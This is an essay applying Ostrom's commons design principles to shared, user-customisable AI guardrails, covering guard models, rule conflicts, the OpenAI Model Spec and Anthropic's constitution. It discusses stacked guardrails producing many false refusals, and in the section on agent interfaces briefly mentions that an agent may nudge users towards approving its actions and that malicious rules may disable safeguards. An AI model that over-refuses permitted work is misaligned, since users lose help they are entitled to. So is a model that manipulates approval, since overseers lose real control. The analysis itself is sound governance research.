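# Ostrom's design principles and the governance of shared, user-customisable AI guardrails

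## Ostrom's eight principles and how well they are supported

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how communities govern shared pastures, forests, fisheries, irrigation canals and similar resources. She received the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for this work. Its best-known result is a list of eight "design principles", which are features she found in arrangements that had lasted for generations, some for centuries, and did not find in those that had collapsed.

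AI guardrails raise some of the same problems. A guardrail is a rule, together with the software that enforces it, that limits what an assistant accepts or produces. When many users share a set of guardrails and can adjust some of them, while the company that makes the assistant controls the rest, somebody has to decide who may change a rule, who checks that people follow it and who maintains the set. Villagers who shared a pasture had to make the same decisions. How much we can learn from them depends first on what Ostrom found and how well her findings have held up.

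### Hardin's pasture

Before Ostrom, much of the debate about shared resources started from a parable in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined herdsmen grazing their animals on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore has reason to keep adding animals.

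Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and one more animal is worth 1 to its owner but destroys grazing worth 3. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.3, and comes out 0.7 ahead, while the group is 2 worse off. The group should stop adding animals once the damage from the next one exceeds 1, but an individual owner has no reason to stop until it exceeds 10.

Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". As remedies, he considered selling the resource as private property, or keeping it public and rationing the right to enter. More generally, he recommended coercion, provided a majority of the people affected agreed to it. He applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something harmful into a shared place instead of taking something out.

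Ostrom argued that many real commons are used by a definite group of people who keep others out and limit what each member takes. Such commons are very different from Hardin's pasture, which has no rules and is open to anyone with a cow. *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions* (Ostrom, 2008) summed up what two decades of field studies had established about these groups. Some users of a shared resource, though not all, will spend considerable time working out rules, follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others do too, watch one another, and punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off.

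Standard economic theory could not explain this. Everyone in the group benefits from good rules whether or not they helped to write them, so a purely self-interested user would leave the writing to others, which economists call free-riding. Users have the same incentive to leave enforcement to others. In theory, people who could not stop themselves from overusing a shared resource should also fail to write and enforce rules for it, and sometimes they do. Ostrom reports that in laboratory games, people who decide anonymously and cannot communicate overharvest as the theory predicts, but groups that can talk face to face do not.

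Hardin later narrowed his claim in an encyclopedia article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which ties inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged" commons. The article mentions English pastures that survived because custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. The remaining question is who can manage a commons and under what conditions.

### What counts as a common-pool resource

Ostrom's main book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), defines a common-pool resource by two properties. First, the resource is large enough that keeping people out is costly, though not impossible. Second, what people take from it is subtractable, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. For example, fish caught by one boat are no longer available to the next. A weather forecast has only the first property, since any number of people can use it without using it up. Economists call such a resource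 a public good, and it cannot be overused.

Ostrom also distinguished the resource system (the fishing ground, the canal) from the units that people draw from it (the tons of fish, the cubic metres of water). A renewable resource lasts as long as people withdraw units no faster, on average, than the system replaces them. The system also needs upkeep, and every farmer along a canal gains when somebody repairs it, including those who did not help. Users are therefore tempted both to take too much and to contribute too little.

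Ostrom's examples of shared resources included man-made ones such as bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, whose users compete for processing time. She also observed that designing and enforcing a set of rules is like providing a local public good. This is relevant to guardrails because they are rules.

Ostrom (2005) names three levels of rules in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*. Operational rules govern daily use, such as which farmer may open the sluice on Tuesday. Collective-choice rules govern how people change the operational rules, for instance by a vote at the yearly meeting. Constitutional-choice rules settle who has a vote at that meeting and who may alter the voting procedure. An institution can keep the upper levels fairly steady while the operational rules change often. Ostrom adopted a definition under which an institution is "robust" only if it has lasted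 a long time and its members have revised its operational rules under some higher-level procedure.

### The eight principles

Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies and coded the usable ones, hoping to identify specific rules that successful communities had in common. The cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who could join and 112 about what members could take, when and where, but no single rule distinguished the communities that lasted. Ostrom recalls rereading cases for weeks and thinking she was "a dope" for missing the pattern. She then looked for broader similarities among the rules of the lasting communities and checked whether the failed ones shared them.

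The list below puts into plainer language the wording that Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás used to test the principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They split each of principles 1, 2 and 4 in two, making eleven parts.

1. Clear boundaries. (1A) Everyone knows who has the right to use the resource. (1B) Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends.
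2. Rules that fit. (2A) The limits on use suit local conditions. (2B) What people get out is in proportion to the labour, materials or money they put in.
3. Participation. Most people who live under the operational rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring. (4A) Monitors actively check the state of the resource and the behaviour of its users. (4B) The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
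5. Graduated sanctions. Rule-breakers face penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
6. Dispute settlement. Users and officials have quick, cheap and local ways to resolve conflicts.
7. Freedom to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting. Where the resource is part of something larger, people govern it in layers, with small units inside bigger ones.

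These principles rest on a shared view of how people cooperate. Most users will limit their use if they expect others to do the same, but will stop doing so if they begin to feel exploited. As Ostrom puts it, "No one likes being a sucker!" Clear membership reassures a fisher that strangers will not take the fish he left in the water, and monitoring reassures him about his neighbours. The first penalty is often too small to deter anyone, but the offender learns from it that people noticed and are still willing to trust him. Cox and colleagues likewise describe the principles as conditions under which trust and reciprocity (returning cooperation for cooperation) can grow and last.

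Ostrom's principles are regularities she noticed in existing institutions. She did not think that irrigators had them in mind, just as not every painter has studied theories of composition. When critics feared that planners would use the list as a blueprint, she shared their concern and said that the rules have to match the place and the people. She claimed that a group whose institution meets most of the principles is more likely to survive disturbances, and that a group whose institution meets none will probably fail fairly soon. She doubted that anyone could list conditions both necessary and sufficient for success, and suggested turning the principles into questions, such as who monitors the system and what incentives they have to do it well.

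### The test on 77 cases

In the main test of the principles, Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's 1990 book that evaluated them, explicitly or implicitly, and scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and statistical studies 3.50. The nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33, so much of the opposition came from abstract arguments about the principles.

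They drew 77 individual cases from the detailed studies. They coded a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown of collective action and management. They left ambiguous outcomes blank. They also coded each of the eleven parts as present or absent, or left it blank if the author had not mentioned it or had been too vague. A case supports a principle if it succeeded with the feature or failed without it. The other two combinations count against the principle.

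| Part | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Cases for : against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 35 : 3 | 11.7 |
| 2B Benefits proportional to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 20 : 2 | 10.0 |
| 1A Clear who the users are | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 53 : 10 | 5.3 |
| 2A Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 25 : 5 | 5.0 |
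| 4A Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 50 : 13 | 3.8 |
| 6 Dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 32 : 10 | 3.2 |
| 3 Users take part in changing rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 36 : 13 | 2.8 |
| 5 Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 25 : 11 | 2.3 |
| 1B Clear limits of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 29 : 13 | 2.2 |
| 7 Freedom to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 35 : 16 | 2.2 |
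| 8 Nesting | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 34 : 17 | 2.0 |

Every part has at least twice as many cases for it as against it, a good result for a list Ostrom was "very uncertain" about when she published it. The ranking of the parts is much less certain than the overall support for them.

The two highest ratios rest on very few opposing cases. Proportional benefits has only two. If the coders had judged two of its supporting cases as opposing, its ratio would have dropped from 10.0 to 4.5, below the ratio for clear membership. The same change would have lowered the ratio for accountable monitors from 11.7 to 6.6. Only nine failures in the whole collection had usable information about whom the monitors answered to.

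Missing data is the larger worry, because only 22 of the 77 cases could be counted for proportional benefits and only 38 for accountable monitors. The gaps are unlikely to be random. A field researcher who sees a community thriving under guards it chose will probably write about the guards, while one who studies a ruined forest may never ask who paid them. If so, the missing cases would be less favourable to the principles than the recorded ones, though nobody can tell by how much.

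A ratio of 2.0 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most cases in the nesting row had nested layers and most succeeded, so many would have counted as support by chance. If nesting and success were unrelated, the same totals would give about 29 cases for and 22 against, a ratio of 1.3. Cox and colleagues tested each of the eleven parts for significance, and ten passed at the usual 5 per cent level, while nesting narrowly missed at 6.5 per cent. But running eleven tests makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by eleven, a common and rather strict correction, would leave six parts significant: both halves of principle 2, both halves of principle 4, clear membership, and participation in changing the rules.

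This evidence does not establish cause and effect. Cox and colleagues mention a study of 95 Indian forests in which villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble. Conversely, a healthy fishery can give people the means and patience to meet regularly. The reviewers also worked at Ostrom's university and drew partly on its library of writings about the commons. They tried to limit bias by using two scorers, though not for every case, taking the lower score when the scorers disagreed, and deferring to the original author's reading over their own.

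### Combinations matter more than single principles

Counting one principle at a time cannot show whether the principles depend on each other. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries), with three coders per case. They also used a stricter definition of success, which required the resource to be free of ecological deterioration and its users to be free of conflict and problems of trust. By that definition, 39 cases succeeded and 30 did not.

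The successes had on average 8.7 of the eleven parts and the failures 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six parts, 30 per cent of the irrigation systems succeeded, 20 per cent of the forests and none of the fisheries. With more than nine parts, the rates were 86, 83 and 100 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven parts succeeded, which contradicts those percentages. The gap between 8.7 and 4.3 is large, but it may partly reflect how thoroughly people described their cases. The published totals add up only if the researchers counted unmentioned parts as absent, so a case study with little detail would score low whatever the community was like.

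The team studied combinations of features with qualitative comparative analysis, a method that uses Boolean algebra to find which sets of conditions occur together with an outcome. The method needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. In those cases, four sets of features led to success. Most of the sets included clear limits of the resource, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and dispute settlement, and each included five or six further features. No single feature was enough by itself. Clear boundaries, for example, were common in failures as well as successes.

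Eleven yes-or-no conditions allow 2,048 combinations, so 27 cases can cover very few of them. Baggio and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all 69 cases, once treating every blank as "absent" and once as "present". The exact combinations changed, and the team warns against treating any of them as a general solution. The broader pattern held across resource types: rules that suit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were common in successes and rare in failures. Adding graduated sanctions to those two raised the chance of success further. Their modest 2.3 in the earlier count is therefore not enough reason to dismiss them, since a feature that does little alone can help considerably when combined with others.

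How much the rest mattered depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered most where the resource moves about, as tuna do. Monitoring mattered more where the resource stays put or runs through canals. Accountable monitors seemed important for irrigation and forests and much less so for fisheries, but 13 of the 20 fisheries had no information on this, so the contrast may partly reflect the missing data. These details seem less reliable than the general finding that a principle's importance depends on the physical character of what people share, and software rules differ from forests even more than fisheries do.

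The 69 cases came from the earlier 77, so this was not an independent replication. Baggio and colleagues found discrepancies between their coding and that of Cox and colleagues, which showed how much judgement such work involves. They called for better guidelines.

### Criticisms and replies

The first principle has drawn the most criticism. Critics whom Cox and colleagues quote, including Cleaver and Turner, find it too rigid. Herders in dry parts of Africa move with the rain, negotiate access with their neighbours and share overlapping zones. A planner who insists on a fixed list of members and a fixed border may wreck an arrangement that works. Ostrom replied that boundaries can be clear without being fixed. A herding people may have one boundary for most of the year, another for normal seasons and a third for drought, and its members know which applies. Several of the critics accept that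 the land should not be open to everyone, so the disagreement is mostly about how outsiders apply the principle.

A more troubling objection is that a community can satisfy the principles on paper while powerful people run it for their own benefit. Everyone may belong to the village assembly, for example, while a few families make the decisions. Ostrom answered that such a community does not meet principle 3, and probably not principle 2 either, because the elite takes the benefits and leaves others the costs. Her answer is reasonable, but it means that nobody can tell whether an institution meets the principles just by reading its statutes. Someone has to find out who actually makes the decisions, and the coders in both reviews depended on what the original researcher had noticed. Morrow and Hull, who studied a forestry cooperative that foreign donors had set up in Peru, wanted the wording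 changed to require that users be able to defend the resource against outsiders in practice. Ostrom called this "a positive step forward".

Other critics think the list leaves out what matters most. Some point to trust and legitimacy, or to people's dependence on one another. Others point to markets, since a community may care less about its forest once its members earn their living elsewhere. Cox and colleagues concede that the list is incomplete. Ostrom defended it by arguing that many of the missing factors explain why people organise in the first place, whereas her principles concern why some arrangements last. This distinction is useful, but it also means the principles offer less guidance to anyone starting from nothing.

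Ostrom's findings came from small communities, and scholars such as Berkes and Young doubt that they extend to much larger systems. Cox and colleagues had no data on large systems without a community at their centre, though they thought it plausible that proportionality, dispute settlement, participation and nesting would still apply there. Hardin's encyclopedia article describes the effect of size on the Hutterites, a religious people in North America who hold their goods in common. Shame keeps members contributing in small colonies, he writes, but as a colony approaches 150 people they begin to give less and ask for more. An AI assistant can have many millions of users, most of whom will never meet. Its shared guardrails would also be new, and *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles* (Gari, Newton and colleagues, 2017) lists the performance of young institutions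 among the gaps in earlier reviews.

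## How customisable guardrails work, and who can change which rule

Suppose that 300 schools use the same AI tutoring assistant and share a set of 60 rules for it, relying on techniques that already exist. One rule strips pupils' phone numbers and addresses out of messages. Another bars the assistant from writing graded homework, and a third bars it from discussing religion. These 60 rules are in addition to the fixed rules, which the developer (the company that makes the assistant) sets for everyone and no school can change. Any school may propose a change to the 60 shared rules, and if the schools adopt it, it takes effect in all 300.

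Whether Ostrom's principles apply to shared, user-customisable guardrails depends partly on what a rule does to a message and who has the technical power to edit the rule.

### One message, step by step

A pupil types her name and phone number and asks the assistant to write her history essay on the Reformation, which is due tomorrow.

The input check comes first. A pattern-matching program blanks out the phone number before the text leaves the school's system, so the company that runs the model never receives the number. The schools could also use input rules to block the request itself, but most requests for help with an essay are harmless, so suppose they let it through.

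The model then writes a reply. The developer has trained it to follow the fixed rules, and it has usually received instructions in advance, in a text called a system prompt. Suppose those instructions rule out writing graded work, but the model produces an outline followed by four finished paragraphs.

The output check compares the reply with the rules before the pupil sees it, and finds a breach. How the software responds is a separate choice. It can cut out the offending part (redaction), stop the whole reply (blocking), show the pupil a warning that explains the rule, or pass the matter to a teacher (escalation). In some designs, the reply goes back to the model with an explanation for another attempt.

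The check can block something harmless, which is a false refusal, as when the rule on religion stops an ordinary question about Martin Luther. It can also miss a violation, perhaps because the model labelled the finished essay "a sample". Making a rule stricter usually reduces missed violations but causes more false refusals.

False refusals also add up as a rule set grows, so rules that each look accurate can together block many harmless replies. If each of the 60 rules wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless replies, and the errors were independent, the whole set would block about 45 per cent of harmless replies (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). At 0.1 per cent per rule, it would still block about 6 per cent. Real errors overlap, so the true figures would be lower.

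### An early blueprint

Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu (2024), in *AI Ethics by Design*, gave an early full description of a guardrail that people without technical training could assemble themselves. They thought existing tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, were too rigid or too technical. Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate AI model that checks whether a conversation breaks a given rule. It came with a fixed list of harms, such as violence, illegal weapons and self-harm, and adapting it to other concerns took skills that most users lack.

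The design has three types of rule. Static rules match fixed patterns, such as an email address or a Social Security number. They are predictable but work only for text in a recognisable format. Natural-language rules are sentences that a user types, such as "avoid conversation about religion". Trained-classifier rules use a small model that learns from the user's examples of what to allow and what to deny. A school, for example, could collect requests for help to allow and requests for finished homework to deny. With enough examples, a classifier can be more precise than a natural-language rule, but collecting them takes work.

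Natural-language rules appeal most to ordinary users and are the hardest to enforce. Šekrst and colleagues did not want to rely on an outside company's language model to check another model, so they suggested two alternatives. The software could use keyword lists and programs that detect a text's tone, or an organisation could run an openly available language model on its own machines, which keeps its data in-house. These options would give very different results. A keyword list for religion would probably flag "church" in a lesson on the Reformation and miss a conversation about what happens after death.

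Users combine rules into policies. By default, the software applies static rules first, then natural-language rules, then classifiers, but users can change the order. An input policy governs what people may ask, and an output policy what the model may answer. An "assistant" combines these two policies with a system prompt and a choice of actions to take if a policy is breached. The provider can supply ready-made rules, which each customer can add to or alter.

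All three authors have ties to Preamble, which makes the product the paper describes, and they report no data. Their criticisms of rival tools therefore come from a competitor who did not test those tools. The paper is useful as a description of a design, but it gives no reason to believe that the design catches more violations, or blocks fewer harmless messages, than any other.

### When two rules clash

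Šekrst and colleagues expected that a user's own values would very rarely contradict each other in practice. That may be true of one school, but it is a much less safe assumption when 300 schools add rules to a shared set, where 60 rules make 1,770 pairs that could conflict. The paper's proposal for handling clashes therefore matters more for a shared rule set than for the single customers it was designed for.

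The proposal treats each policy as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means exactly opposite. Šekrst and colleagues describe clashes as complete (−1) or limited (around −0.9), and as permanent or dependent on the situation. They suggest five ways to handle these clashes.

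The schools might adopt two rules at different meetings: "Always tell a teacher when a pupil mentions self-harm" and "Never pass on what a pupil says in a private session". These rules conflict when a pupil mentions self-harm in a private session.

Weighted averaging counts each rule in proportion to its strength. This makes sense for matters of degree, such as how formal the tutor should sound, but the software cannot partly tell a teacher. If the first rule has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, the software could tell a teacher in six cases out of ten, which nobody would want. It could follow the heavier rule, which amounts to ranking the rules. Or it could send an anonymous notice, which leaves the teacher unable to help and still breaks the promise of privacy. Šekrst and colleagues concede that averaging struggles when rules are completely opposed.

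A strict order of precedence settles the conflict. If the self-harm rule ranks higher, the teacher hears about it. The paper acknowledges that a rule people barely care about can then override one they care about deeply. Somebody also has to draw up the ranking, which is harder for 300 schools than for one.

The hybrid method averages by default and switches to the ranking when two rules cancel each other out. Another method picks the rule by context, so privacy takes priority where personal information is at stake, and openness does where the public is owed an explanation. Here the context is both private and urgent, so it supports both rules. The schools would have to write an exception, such as "private, unless a pupil may be in danger". I see this as a better rule more than a method for resolving clashes, and it is probably the right answer whenever someone has foreseen the problem.

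The last method is to ask a person. This works well while people are drafting the rules, but badly when a pupil is waiting for a reply at eleven at night.

The hybrid also needs software that detects the clash, and cosine similarity looks poorly suited to this. The paper does not specify how to turn a policy into a vector. The simplest way is to count words. "Always give the answer" and "Never give the answer" share three of their four words, so their similarity is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75, and the contradictory pair looks like a near-duplicate. "Do not discuss religion" shares no words with either and scores 0. Word counts are never negative, so this method could not produce a −1.

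Language models can produce subtler vectors, but guardrails usually use these to find texts with similar content. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that the paper discusses, uses them to match a user's request to the nearest stored request. Contradictory rules are nearly always about the same subject, so there is little reason to expect their vectors to point in opposite directions.

A more promising idea is to build the vectors from what the rules require. With 100 test messages from private sessions, one of which mentions self-harm, each rule's vector has one entry per message: +1 if the rule requires telling a teacher, −1 if it forbids this, and 0 if it does neither. The self-harm rule gets a single +1 and 99 zeros, a vector of length 1. The privacy rule gets −1 a hundred times, a vector of length 10. Their similarity is −1 / (1 × 10) = −0.1, close to "unrelated". The rules still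 contradict each other, because no reply to the self-harm message can satisfy both, but averaging over many messages hides this. Schools would do better to look for such messages directly, by writing awkward test cases for each new rule.

Šekrst and colleagues also warn that two opposed rules, if no others are active, leave the system "ethically blind". Their description of enforcement suggests instead that a guardrail set to block would block every reply on the subject. The software acts when it finds a breach of any rule in a policy, and if one rule requires an answer and another forbids it, every possible reply breaks one of them. The schools would notice this, and it is at least easier to spot than a tutor without guidance.

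### Guard models that accept any written rule

The 2024 design was weakest at enforcing rules written as plain sentences. Researchers have since trained guard models for this task. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a business often cares about things that no list of harms includes. Air Canada, for example, had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

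The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Typical rules were "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". Language models then generated conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke a policy. For testing, the team made 543 more examples, using rules that were not in the training data.

They report results as F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error. If a guard catches c violations, misses m and raises f false alarms, then F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f). A guard that catches 73 of 100 violations and flags 27 harmless replies scores 73 per cent.

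| Model | F1 on unfamiliar written rules | Average F1 on six standard safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8 billion parameters) | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, on which DynaGuard builds | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| NemoGuard | 23.7 | 72.3 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

The five guard models at the bottom of the table did far better on familiar harms than on unfamiliar rules. A training experiment with a smaller model also suggests that learning to recognise harms such as hate speech does little to help a model enforce an unfamiliar rule, such as one about discounts. The smaller model scored 33.3 on the unfamiliar rules when trained only on safety data, and 75.4 when trained on the team's varied policies.

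DynaGuard beats GPT-4o-mini by only three points, on a test made by the same team that built DynaGuard's training data. GPT-4o-mini was also a small general model from 2024, so the result does not show how DynaGuard would compare with the models of late 2026. DynaGuard's lead over the older guard models is much too large for these doubts to matter. Still, with a score of 73, DynaGuard makes many errors that a school would have to deal with.

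The team found that Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. To get reliable labels for their training data, they had a larger model check one rule at a time, because general models judge best that way. The 60 school rules would fall in the less accurate range if a guard model read them all at once. Checking them separately would probably be more accurate, but would take up to 60 model calls for every reply.

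DynaGuard can also explain its verdicts. The team used it to send faulty replies back to another model, Ministral-8B, for correction. Ministral's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3 to 63.8 per cent, while three other guard models brought no improvement. In the essay example, the tutor might be able to drop the four finished paragraphs and keep the outline, so the pupil gets some help instead of a refusal.

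In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that work the same way. A business supplies a written policy along with the text to check, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The business can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Since anyone who can write a sentence can then change a rule, technical skill no longer limits who takes part, and the limits have to come from permissions.

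The same kind of rule now applies to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as shopping or editing files, with little supervision. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agents and identified six recurring interface features. One lets users write their own rules, for instance about when the agent must ask for approval. A user's rule overrides any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions.

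Feng and colleagues studied interfaces and did not measure how well agents follow the rules. They note that rules may be ambiguous, that an agent may nudge its user towards saying yes, and that a malicious rule may switch off built-in safeguards. They want someone to detect and remove malicious rules, so there is a case for limits that the user cannot edit, even in a private set of rules.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let people change

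The largest AI companies write down which limits are fixed. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI calls businesses that build products on its models "developers", and Anthropic calls such businesses "operators". In the schools example, the schools have this role and the pupils are the end users.

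According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and end users direct the model within the limits set by both. A school's instruction can therefore limit what its pupils may ask the model to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how hard each kind of rule is to change.

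| Kind of rule | Examples | What it takes to change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | No help with making a bomb; extra safeguards for people under 18 | Only OpenAI can change it |
| User-level defaults | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level defaults | Tone, style | An instruction, or hints in the conversation |

The middle row is meant to stop the model from changing its behaviour without being asked. The tutor should not start agreeing with a pupil's political views just because the pupil seems to hold them strongly. If a teacher asks for a one-sided speech for a debating class, the model may write one, because the request is explicit and everyone can see what has changed.

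Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the October revision left this hierarchy basically intact. The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style. It also changed the requirement to control and report the side effects of the model's actions from a hard rule to a default that an explicit instruction can override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he cites an AI model's opinion that it makes little difference in practice. The new text also bars the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden task.

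Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution for its model Claude. The January 2026 version contains a short list of "hard constraints", such as one against giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, rigid rules now apply only to these constraints, while the rest of the document explains why certain behaviour matters so that Claude can use judgement in new situations.

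Anthropic has Claude take instructions from three parties: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and end users. The company may also issue further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice or cybersecurity, provided they never conflict with Claude's constitution. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of businesses and users, and he credits the company for putting this in writing (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

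Businesses can still adjust many of Claude's behaviours. *Claude's New Constitution*, zenvanriel's guide for engineers, lists tone, the length and format of replies, explicit content on suitable platforms, and restrictions to one subject. But businesses cannot remove certain protections for end users. Under the January text, Claude should tell people what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. A school could limit the tutor to mathematics, but the tutor should still give a pupil in danger the phone number for emergency services.

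Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character. In practice, a group of schools can use OpenAI's levels to look up whether a proposed rule is allowed. With Anthropic, the extremes are clear, but it may be harder to predict how Claude will treat an unusual rule in the middle. Because Claude uses judgement, however, it may handle a badly drafted rule more sensibly than if it read the rule literally.

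Both documents take effect mainly through training, whereas the checks in the Preamble design and DynaGuard sit outside the model. OpenAI stresses that the Spec covers only the model's behaviour, and that its products have other layers, such as monitoring and policy enforcement. Training does not guarantee obedience, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec.

### Private settings, copied rules and joint rules

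Nearly everything described so far is a private setting. When a business or a person adjusts the assistant they use, nobody else's copy changes. If one school finds that its rule on religion blocks history lessons and fixes the wording, the other 299 still have to discover the problem for themselves.

Copied rules are a step further. Someone publishes a rule, and others paste it into their own settings and edit it as they like. This too exists today. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that OpenAI released an earlier version of the Model Spec under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and alter the text without asking. Hoover and colleagues also published their data, including the policies. Copying saves the work of writing a rule from scratch, but the copies soon diverge. When the original author corrects a mistake, other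 users get the correction only if they notice it and copy the rule again.

In a jointly governed rule set, the schools all use one live version and decide together how to change it, so corrections and mistakes both reach every school at once. Ostrom's principles would apply most directly to this arrangement, but for AI guardrails it is still a proposal, and nobody appears to run one. The Preamble design lets a provider supply rules and each customer alter its own, but it has no procedure for customers to change a common set.

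OpenAI's handling of the Spec has some elements of joint governance. The company collects public feedback and says that many changes have come from it. But its own staff make the formal proposals and approve the final text, and outsiders have no vote.

Most of the software for a shared set of rules already exists. A guard model can apply 60 shared rules as easily as 60 private ones, with the same errors. The 300 schools would still have to agree on who may edit the shared rules, and a careless edit by one school could stop a history lesson at another.

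## What is shared, and who belongs to the group

A common-pool resource must be subtractable, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Written rules don't seem to meet this condition, because when one school copies another's rule on phone numbers, the first school still has the rule and it works as well as before. Shared rules look more like a public good, so Ostrom's principles, which she drew from pastures, forests and fisheries, may not apply to them.

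Pollock makes this objection about knowledge in general in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*. He argues that people cannot destroy knowledge by overusing it, so Hardin's tragedy of the commons cannot happen to it. The danger is that too little gets produced, because everyone would like someone else to do the work. If ten people guard a city at night, one can probably take a nap, but the city is in trouble if all ten do. On this view, the schools should worry about who writes and tests the rules, and need not limit how much anyone uses them.

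Pollock was responding to Hess and Ostrom's *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), a book that Ostrom edited with the librarian Charlotte Hess. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Hess and Ostrom also class useful knowledge as a public good. They sort goods by two properties:

| | One person's use leaves as much for others | One person's use leaves less for others |
|---|---|---|
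| Hard to keep people out | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets | Common-pool resources: libraries, irrigation systems |
| Easy to keep people out | Club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |

A library is a different kind of resource from the knowledge inside it. Hess and Ostrom's *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003) separates three things that people call "information". An idea, such as the theory of relativity, loses nothing when people use it. An artifact is an idea in a definite form, such as a book or a computer file. A facility stores artifacts and makes them available, and it deteriorates unless somebody invests in maintaining it. For the schools, the idea is that pupils' phone numbers should stay private, the artifact is the written rule with its test messages, and the facility is the system that holds the live version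 and the people who look after it.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extends this reply to AI, treating data, computing power, models, energy, and "knowledge and evaluation" as resources that communities can hold in common. Guardrails are not on the list, but the last item comes close, as it includes benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and software libraries. Anyone can download a benchmark without leaving less for others, but keeping it useful takes time that people then cannot use for other work. Without upkeep, a benchmark loses its value as models train on its questions, and a library stops working as the software around it changes.

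This answers only half of the objection. Garrido-Merchán counts a resource as subtractable if either uncontrolled use or insufficient upkeep degrades it, and the second condition is too broad. A lighthouse falls down without repairs, but it is still a textbook public good because passing ships do not wear it out. A neglected rule set is similarly an example of Pollock's production problem. To show that the schools share a common-pool resource, one has to identify something that one school's actions can deplete for the others. The most likely candidates are reviewers' time, the reliability of the rules, and the developer's and the public's tolerance for incidents.

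### Reviewers' time

Suppose each of the 300 schools proposes one change a month, and a reviewer needs half an hour to test it against the existing 60 rules. That makes 150 hours of work a month, about one full-time job. If AI tools let each school draft ten proposals with the effort one used to take, the work grows to 1,500 hours. Reviewers' time is subtractable, because an hour spent on one school's proposal is not available for another's.

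Open-source software projects, which let outsiders propose changes to shared code, have already had this problem. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes reviewer capacity as a finite shared resource that contributors overuse, because AI has made contributions easy to generate while checking them still takes an expert's time. In one team, six reviewers faced 30 proposed changes a day. The evidence comes largely from 1,154 posts in online discussions where developers used the phrase "AI slop", so it over-represents people with complaints.

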